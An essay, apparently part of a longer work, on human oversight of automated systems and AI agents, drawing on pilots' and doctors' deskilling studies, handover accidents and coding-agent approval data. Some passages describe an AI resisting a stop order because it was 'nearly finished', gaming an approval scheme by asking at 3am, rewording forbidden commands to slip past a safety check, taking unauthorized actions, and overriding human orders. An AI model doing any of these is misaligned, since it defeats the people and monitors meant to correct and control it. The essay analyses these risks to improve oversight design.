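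Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that hand skills also suffer when measured precisely enough. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Long-haul pilots both use automation heavily and make only a few flights a month, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, and hand flying may become less exact long before it becomes unsafe.

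### Doctors who got an AI assistant

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Depending on the date, doctors worked with or without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

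On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that only compared days with the AI on to days with it off would credit the AI with a gain of about three points, even though the rate was 28.4% before the AI arrived. (The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance.) Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems for this reason. The same problem affects any attempt to measure what supervision adds, because a person's unaided performance can change after the machine arrives.

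The drop has several other possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. The workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022 and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were rushing.

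The drop was also uneven. The combined rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women's starting rate was unusually high, so part of their drop may be a return to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same.

Even if the AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and in the later period they still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which is closer to complacency than to skill decay. In a published letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors may have focused more on other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall.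 In their reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating.

Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but there was almost no change once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. A modest loss is still possible, since the plausible range for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23%.

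Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect might be real but disappear once the AI is removed. Data from a Japanese hospital with AI in half its examination rooms count somewhat against this (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were best at the start kept improving. But three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss.

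Doctors' detection rate can also stay steady while what they find changes. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suggest that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. Okumura's group replies in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that unmeasured differences between patients are a more likely cause. The cancers averaged 20 mm across, which the group considers too large for an AI marker to matter much.

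*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. That study is weak evidence that experienced doctors lose a skill within months of getting AI help, because it was a single before-and-after comparison in which the workload doubled, and two other studies found no decline. None of the three studies tested doctors who had gone years without doing the task unaided.

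### Skills that people never learn

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to review an agent's code.

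*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects similar trials, including one by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students and one by Contractor and Reyes. In one experiment from another paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fraction problems and could get a full solution by asking.

| Trial | People | Help | Later performance without AI, compared with people who had no AI |
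|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000, including all groups | Chatbot that gave answers | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | Chatbot limited to hints | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Coding assistant | 50% on the quiz, against 67% |
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | 1,222 over several trials | AI that gave solutions on request | Lower by about 0.42 standard deviations |
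| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | AI assistant | Higher by 0.27 standard deviations |

Learning with AI doesn't have to leave people less skilled. In Bastani's trial, students did 48% better on practice problems with a chatbot that gave answers and 127% better with one that gave hints, so no one could tell from the practice scores that one group was learning less. Contractor and Reyes found that people who asked the assistant to explain things gained the most, while people who had it write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away. Shen and Tamkin found the lowest scores among developers who handed the whole task to the AI.

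However, people in those two trials chose how to use the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that random assignment in the programming experiment shows the average effect of having the assistant, but not the effect of using it in a particular way. The developers who delegated may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. Bastani's trial is better evidence on this point because the researchers chose which students got hints.

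Most of these trials tested people soon after they had used the AI. Fan describes one exception, in which Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. There is less evidence about skill at checking work than about skill at doing it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which people's accuracy on new items right after using AI declined from week to week. Their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, but the paper does not treat the result as proof of lasting skill loss.

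A manager can easily miss fading skills. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute afterwards, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, although the people who asked may have been weaker to begin with. A company that promotes junior programmers to reviewers based on their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate how well they work without AI.

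### The same approval rule, year after year

If reviewers' skills fade, an approval rule becomes less valuable each year even though nobody has changed it. In the earlier example, an agent made one £10,000 mistake in every thousand actions, and each review was worth nearly £8 at a hit rate of 0.9. Suppose the reviewer no longer writes code herself, and her hit rate falls by a fifth every year while wages and the delay stay the same. Each review is then worth £4.61 after two years and £1.80 after five, and after ten it loses money.

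The rate of decline in this example is invented, and no published study appears to have measured it for people who review AI agents. The real decline could be much slower, since reviewing is a kind of practice, and the best Japanese doctors improved while working with AI half the time. But Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. A programmer who repairs a payment system finds out whether the repair works, while a reviewer who approves someone else's repair may hear nothing unless it fails badly.

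She may also start to refuse more good actions, because code she no longer understands looks risky to her. If she could no longer tell good actions from bad and stopped 3% of both, each review would lose about 85p. That loss would come from her lack of practice, not from the agent's willingness to accept her decisions.

A trial in the first month will therefore underestimate the later capability tax, because its reviewers did the job by hand until recently. Newly hired reviewers who have always worked with AI may perform from the start like the programmer in her fifth year. Meanwhile, the agent will probably improve, which raises the standard a reviewer must meet. In the off-switch example, the more reliable robot gained only from a reviewer who erred less than 5% of the time, so a reviewer whose error rate rose from 4% to 8% would go from helping it to hindering it.

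### Practice requirements and rotation

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

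Aviation rules require pilots to practice. Casner and colleagues explain that pilots may go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which demands more thinking. The shorter limit matches the 1971 finding that cognitive skills fade faster than hand skills. But the rules don't protect airline pilots from losing skills to automation, because these pilots fly constantly and can meet the requirement without navigating for themselves.

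The content of the practice matters too. Seven of the 16 pilots in the Boeing simulator said that they at least sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the test could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result gives companies reason to doubt that repeating the same exercise every quarter will maintain their reviewers' skills.

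Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend moving pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul flying. Their finding about recent practice supports this, since it suggests that a little regular flying helps more than a long career, but they didn't test whether rotation works. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off and record doctors' results with and without it separately. Detection fell at the Polish centers even though doctors there already worked without AI about half the time. If the fall was real, alternating didn't prevent it. Doctors in Japan who also alternated showed no decline. Neither study varied how much time doctors spent without AI, so they can't show how much is enough.

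Practice can cost less than the loss of skill it prevents. Suppose the reviewer in the example checks 200 actions a day and spends one working day a month fixing bugs without the agent, which costs £300, including someone to cover for her. She reviews 3,800 actions on the other 19 days, and each percentage point on her hit rate over those days is worth £380. The practice day would pay for itself if it kept her hit rate one point higher than it would be without practice.

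Practice days can only maintain a skill that someone has already learned, and Casner and colleagues caution that their findings assume pilots mastered the basics first. New reviewers may need to do the work unaided for a time before they approve an agent's version of it, or learn with an assistant that gives hints. Another option is for the person to do the work and the AI to comment on it. Fan reports that Kumar and colleagues tried this with 968 people practicing empathetic conversation, and that most of the skills they measured improved by about one standard deviation. It is unknown whether this would work as well for debugging. A company could find out by randomly assigning some of its reviewers to a practice scheme and comparing how many planted errors each group catches a year later.

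## Handing control from one to the other

How a reviewer receives control limits what she can do with it, even if she has kept her skills. Handovers differ in who starts them, how much warning the receiver gets, what the receiver learns about the situation, what the machine does in the meantime, and whose decision takes effect if the person and the machine disagree.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a failed handover on a Boeing 747 that lost an engine off San Francisco at an altitude it could not hold on the other three. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, but the displays gave no clear sign of this. When the crew switched the autopilot off, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. They had chosen when to take over, but the autopilot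 had masked the problem for as long as it could compensate.

At Nagoya in 1994, the co-pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected a mode that makes the autopilot abandon the landing and climb. The pilots kept trying to land, pushing the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. As the autopilot was then designed, they could not override it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Either landing or climbing away would probably have been safe. The aircraft crashed because the crew attempted one while the autopilot attempted the other, with no working rule about which of them prevailed.

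### Waiting for a yes, or acting unless stopped

Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent, in which the machine waits for approval before acting, from management by exception, in which it acts unless someone stops it. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most pilots strongly preferred management by consent, usually because it kept them in control. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, they had a lot to do, or the task mattered less. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point.

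*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself makes no sense, as with an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out a sensible instruction in the wrong way, or does more or less than the pilot expects.

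The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead when they should have stopped it. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. For example, on some aircraft the flight computer deletes all the planned altitude limits when a pilot enters a new runway, and a pilot who doesn't expect the deletion has no reason to look for it. Deleting the limits makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway.

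Poor displays made this worse. Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened one page containing the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In Olson's 1999 thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, pilots with low trust in automation detected fewer conflicts, as did those with high trust in air traffic control.

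These results limit what a consent rule can achieve. A supervisor who notices a conflict can stop the machine under either rule, by refusing under consent or vetoing under exception. If she misses the conflict, she will approve the action or fail to veto it, and the machine will make the same mistake. The two rules give different results mainly when she is away or too slow to answer.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of an agent's bad proposals when she is at her desk, but is away for 10% of proposals. Under consent, the agent waits for her to return, so she stops 60 of every 100 bad actions. Under exception, the agent proceeds without her, so she stops 54. If a clearer display raised her catch rate to 80%, she would stop 72 even under exception, and good proposals would not be held up while she was away. In this case, a clearer display would help more than requiring her approval.

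Consent may also work better if the person does part of the task. Olson describes a system that loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer, so pilots didn't have to type them in. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some of them started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

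### Stepping in too early or too late

Under management by exception, the supervisor also has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers worked through invented incidents under Free Flight, the proposal described earlier to have pilots keep clear of other aircraft themselves. The incidents included failed radios, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

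Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence that the pilots needed help, and taking back control of aircraft reduced the traffic the system could handle and added to their own work. If they waited for better evidence, they had to take over in the middle of a worsening situation. An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone still has to choose the threshold that sets it off. Dekker and Woods found that such alarms typically come too early or too late.

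They also distinguish a problem in the process from a failure to deal with it. Two aircraft on converging paths are a problem, but a controller needs to act only if the pilots aren't handling it. A computer can measure the distance between aircraft much more easily than it can judge whether the crews have a workable plan. Supervisors in newly automated steelworks in the 1970s faced the same difficulty, and often let faults grow because they couldn't tell whether the automation was already correcting them or whether intervening would interfere with it.

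This study examined how experts reason and doesn't show how often controllers would choose the wrong moment. But a supervisor faces the same choice when an AI agent hits an error. Interrupting at once may spoil a repair that was about to work, while waiting may let the agent do further damage as it tries to fix the first mistake.

### How quickly drivers take over

Automated driving provides the most data on sudden handovers. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of drivers taking control back from a car. On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 130 km/h to travel almost 100 metres. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent,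 if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, or if the warning came as a sound or vibration.

Takeover time is usually measured up to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals, which may come before they understand what is happening. A driver who grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds might swerve into a car she hasn't seen, while one who takes four seconds might check the mirror and change lanes safely. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A short average takeover time can therefore mean that drivers were rushed, and a designer who minimises it may make takeovers less safe.

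What drivers were doing beforehand also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies of cars that steer and control their speed without needing constant supervision. The table compares these cars with ordinary driving and with adaptive cruise control, which manages only the speed and the distance to the car in front.

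| | Driving by hand | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, as drivers rated it (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car | 100% | 112% | 261% |

When drivers freed from steering had a reason to watch the road, they noticed more around them than people driving by hand did, but they noticed less when they did something else. The same car can therefore return control to a well-informed driver or to one who first has to work out which lane she is in. Vasta and Biondi found that partial automation left workload about the same, which is consistent with this because drivers of those cars still had to supervise them.

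### Changing the division of work as conditions change

Adaptive automation is meant to avoid abrupt handovers by changing the division of work during the task. The system takes on more when the person is busy or performing badly, and gives work back when things are calm. According to Olson, ordinary cockpit automation tends to do the opposite. It reduces pilots' workload while they are cruising, when they have little to do, and increases it during departure and arrival, when they have to reprogram the automation.

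In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether handing a task back to people would make them more alert to automation failures. They used much the same flight simulation as in the 1993 complacency experiments, over three 30-minute sessions, with automation monitoring the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been missing too many failures took over. The control groups left the task to the automation throughout.

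All groups caught few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more, and the improvement lasted into the final session. This directly supports the earlier suggestion that brief returns to manual work can counter complacency, at least for the following 40 minutes.

Adaptive automation can also add to the person's work if it takes over the wrong task. Sixty students remotely drove a simulated ground robot while watching a video feed for threats and a map for changes. Watching was much harder than driving. For 31 students, the automation played a sound when the map changed, and for the other 29 it drove the robot. The sound helped performance more. Turning the aid on only when the map was busiest, instead of leaving it on all the time, reduced workload for students who had the sound and increased it for those who had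 automatic driving. A system that responds to a rise in workload therefore needs to identify which task is causing it.

### Asking, waiting and postponing

A different problem arises when a machine needs a decision from someone who may not answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe encountered this problem while running software assistants for a research group, as they describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002). Each assistant, called Friday, rescheduled its user's meetings, ordered meals and volunteered the user for presentations.

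At first, Friday learned from past choices when to ask its user. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another, following a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

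Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and postponements. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent act". A D in the sequence stands for a change to the timetable, such as delaying the meeting. A decision at time t is worth

Q(t) − W(t) − D

where Q is the expected quality of the decision, W is the loss from waiting until then, and D is the price of any postponement. (A postponement also reduces later waiting losses.) The best strategy has the highest average value over all the times at which the person might reply.

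Suppose a meeting starts in ten minutes, and Friday doesn't know whether its user will attend. The user's decision is worth 100 points and Friday's is worth 60. Waiting loses nothing until the meeting starts, then 12 points a minute because people are sitting in the room waiting. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes loses 10 points. Until the user replies, the chance of a reply is the same each minute.

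| Strategy | User replies in 5 minutes on average | In 20 minutes | In 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 92 | −46 | About −7,000 |
| Ask, wait 10 minutes, then decide | 95 | 76 | 61 |
| Ask, wait 10 minutes, postpone, wait 15 more, then decide | 98 | 82 | 52 |

For the user who replies in 20 minutes on average, postponing the meeting gives a 53% chance of getting a decision worth 40 points more than Friday's own. That is an expected gain of about 21 points, more than the 10 points that postponing loses. If postponing also inconvenienced a full lecture hall, the loss would be 30 points and Friday should not postpone. Once the meeting has started, another minute of waiting loses 12 points and gains only about two, so Friday should stop waiting.

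Postponing helps most in the middle column, because the user at her desk has probably answered already and the one who is asleep won't answer in the next 15 minutes. Scerri and colleagues find the same pattern in their own model. They also show that no strategy is best in every situation. Under their assumptions, a fixed five-minute limit works well if the agent's decisions are about as good as the user's, but very badly if the user's decisions are ten times better.

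A version of Friday that planned ahead in this way ran for more than six months and made thousands of decisions, which its developers judged consistently sensible. Users still wanted guarantees that it would leave certain decisions to them, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions regardless of the calculation's result.

Those guarantees matter more for an agent that might not share its user's goals, because the calculation assumes that the agent asks in good faith. An agent that would rather decide for itself could send its question at three in the morning and wait the full ten minutes before deciding. It would follow the oversight arrangement exactly without being corrigible. Requiring approval for every payment would prevent this, but it would also delay some good payments until morning.

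### When the machine should prevail

Sometimes there is no time to ask or postpone. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and coordinates instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The controller on duty was covering two workstations alone and noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

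The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board. The controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Following the controller might also have been enough to avoid the collision, because the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. The rules at the time were not clear enough to prevent the crews from giving priority to different sources. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else.

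The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system goes further by moving the controls itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. It waits until almost the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn and was diving.

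The two systems have priority under similar, narrow conditions. There are only seconds to act, so even good human judgment may come too late. The goal is clear, since nobody in the aircraft wants to hit another aircraft or the ground. Engineers could test a fixed rule against a huge number of possible encounters or dives. The intervention ends when the danger has passed, and people then decide where to fly. The autopilot at Nagoya met few of these conditions. It was set to climb while the crew were trying to land, and it didn't give control back.

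Giving these machines priority can increase capability, because a human would decide too late. The people responsible for the F-16 decided in advance when the system should act, and they can change or remove that rule, so a machine can have priority and still be corrigible.

### Refusing an order

Some researchers want machines to overrule people in a wider range of situations. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, starts with the example of guide dogs, which learn to refuse an order to cross when a car is coming. Mirsky wants an artificial assistant to track its standing goals, work out what the person wants and how they plan to get it, and check whether that plan conflicts with the standing goals. If it does, the assistant can suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the order. A more autonomous machine might take control temporarily when it can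 do much better than the person.

The guide dog's refusal comes close to the conditions above, and it leaves the owner safely on the pavement. Another of Mirsky's examples, in which a warehouse robot breaks out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire, is much harder to justify. The robot might save lives, but it might also have misread a sensor, and people put the fence there to contain its mistakes. A robot can refuse an order to move the explosives and still be corrigible, but if it breaks out whenever it judges that it should, people can no longer rely on the fence.

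In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) pay more attention to who makes the final decision. They argue that a machine should refuse only if it can give reasons that justify the refusal, and that users should be able to override some refusals if they have the authority and accept liability.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
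| The machine can't do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

The second and third rows differ because a user can accept a risk to herself but not on behalf of a bystander. But many orders fit more than one row. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. The user could override the refusal if the assistant classes the task as illegal, but not if it classes the emails as a danger to other people. The guide dog is also a problem, because the paper first says that the owner should not be able to overrule it, but later allows users to override refusals that protect only themselves.

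Reasons help a person correct a mistaken refusal, but they take time to read and discuss. An agent that declines to delete a database can give its reasons because the database remains intact during the discussion, while the F-16's system has to pull up before there is time to explain.

### Pausing, resuming and undoing

Most work by AI agents can stop for a while, as deleting a database can, unlike flying a plane towards a mountain. An agent is interruptible if people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and it can't tamper with the controls they use. To prevent tampering, developers put the stop control outside the agent, for instance in the system that runs its commands. People can also take milder measures than shutting the agent down. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a "containment ladder" that begins by limiting how often an agent can use its tools and ends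 with a permanent stop.

How much work an interruption wastes depends on whether the agent can pick up where it left off. Suppose an agent converts 1,000 customer records at one per second, and has to return to its last save point if anyone stops it. With no save points, it has to start over, so a stop at a random moment wastes about 500 seconds of work on average. With three evenly spaced save points, the average falls to about 125 seconds. If each save point takes five seconds to make, the three add 15 seconds to every job, or 1.5%. They save time overall if someone interrupts more than about one job in 25.

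That 1.5% is a capability tax because it applies even when nobody intervenes. It is small and also protects the job against power cuts and crashes, but it only allows the job to be resumed. Reversing what the agent has done also requires a copy of the old records and permission to restore them, and the person who can stop the agent may have neither.

Some actions cannot be undone once they take effect, such as emailing a customer or giving a patient a drug. A pause just before such an action may add only a short delay, but it is useless afterwards. Stopping partway through can also do harm, for example if an agent has taken a customer's money but not yet recorded the order. Designers can group such steps so that the system completes all of them or none, and have it request approval just before the first one.

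An order to stop would then take effect at the end of the current group, perhaps a second or two later. People should set these boundaries in advance. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, one reason models gave for ignoring a genuine order to stop was that they had nearly finished. An agent that decides for itself what counts as nearly finished can use that reason at any point in the job.

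## Approving, interrupting and questioning coding agents

Asking for approval just before an irreversible step helps only if the person reads the request. Coding agents provide the best evidence on whether people do, because they can ask dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans, so that a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment comparing the automatic check with human reviewers.

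### One dangerous command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Anthropic ran the automatic check on the same commands. The company published the totals and the counts of 800 and 6, and the other two counts are calculated by subtraction.

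| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check stopped 89%. With this many testers, their figure could be off by only about two percentage points due to chance.

The testers would also have added very little to the check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, about 5%, which would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands).

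About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. These results fit the laboratory work on complacency, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who approves everything quickly may get through more prompts in a session, which would put more such people in the second group. Even so, 50 prompts is not many for a regular user, since Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, by Anthropic's count.

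### What an approval was worth

The approval-value formula uses these hit rates as h. With the earlier illustrative numbers (one £10,000 mistake per thousand actions, £5 for each good action refused and £1 per review), it reduces to V = 10h − 1.15.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | Value of each review |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer in the earlier example | 90% | £7.85 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | £0.55 |
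| Average tester | 13.6% | £0.21 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | −£0.65 |

An approval rule could therefore go from a small gain to a loss within one session. On these numbers, a rule that stopped requiring approval after a few dozen prompts would be worth more than one that required it all day, even though nobody would review the later commands.

Whether a review gains or loses money, however, depends on how much damage the agent's mistakes do and how often it makes them. If each mistake did £100,000 of damage, even reviews by testers who had seen 50 prompts would gain £3.85 each. If the agent made a £10,000 mistake only once in 10,000 actions, reviews by testers at the start of a session would lose about 98p each.

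### Commands blocked by mistake

A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones but leave the agent unable to work. Anthropic's August announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check. In real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, so they can't be refusing much more than 3% of good actions. If the same was true of the testers, those who had seen 50 prompts were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an ordinary one.

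Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes how the check works. Many harmless actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, skip it. The rest go through a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. A second stage then reasons about each action the filter flagged and can still allow it.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
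|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The second comes from 52 real cases in which the agent attempted a dangerous action the user had not authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Which setting is better depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the fast filter alone is worth £8.92 per action and both stages together are worth £8.28, before running costs. The filter alone is worth more because preventing a £10,000 loss justifies many £5 interruptions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the filter alone is worth 51p and both stages together are worth 81p. All four values are well above what the testers' approvals would be worth in the same conditions.

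If people also had to approve every action the check let through, each review would prevent about 6p of damage and cost £1.15, including the cost of wrongful refusals. This estimate assumes that the check catches 89% of dangerous actions, as it did in August, which would leave about one dangerous action in every 9,000 it lets through. It also assumes that reviewers would catch about 5% of these, as testers did with planted commands that the check missed.

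Users may still be better placed than the check to judge whether they consented to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of code changes without meaning it to overwrite the project's shared history. Asking her about that one action could prevent the mistake, because she knows what she meant. If the agent asked about every command, this question would be hard to notice among dozens of others.

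The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. When the check blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

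This arrangement still relies partly on the agent's willingness to accept a refusal. Suppose an agent kept rewording a forbidden deletion, and each version had an independent 17% chance of getting past the check. It would succeed about 43% of the time before a third block returned control to the user. If it accepted the first refusal, the risk would be 17%.

Other developers have published less. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar check. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Some of those blocks must be correct, so 4% isn't a false-alarm rate and can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%.

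### How far the comparison goes

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer, so an independent replication of the experiment would be useful. However, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for minor design choices to explain.

The setting is a bigger concern because the testers were working outside their own projects. They had nothing to lose from a deleted database and might have been more careful with their own. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving. Such actions may be harder for both people and the check to catch, but nobody has published how often people catch them.

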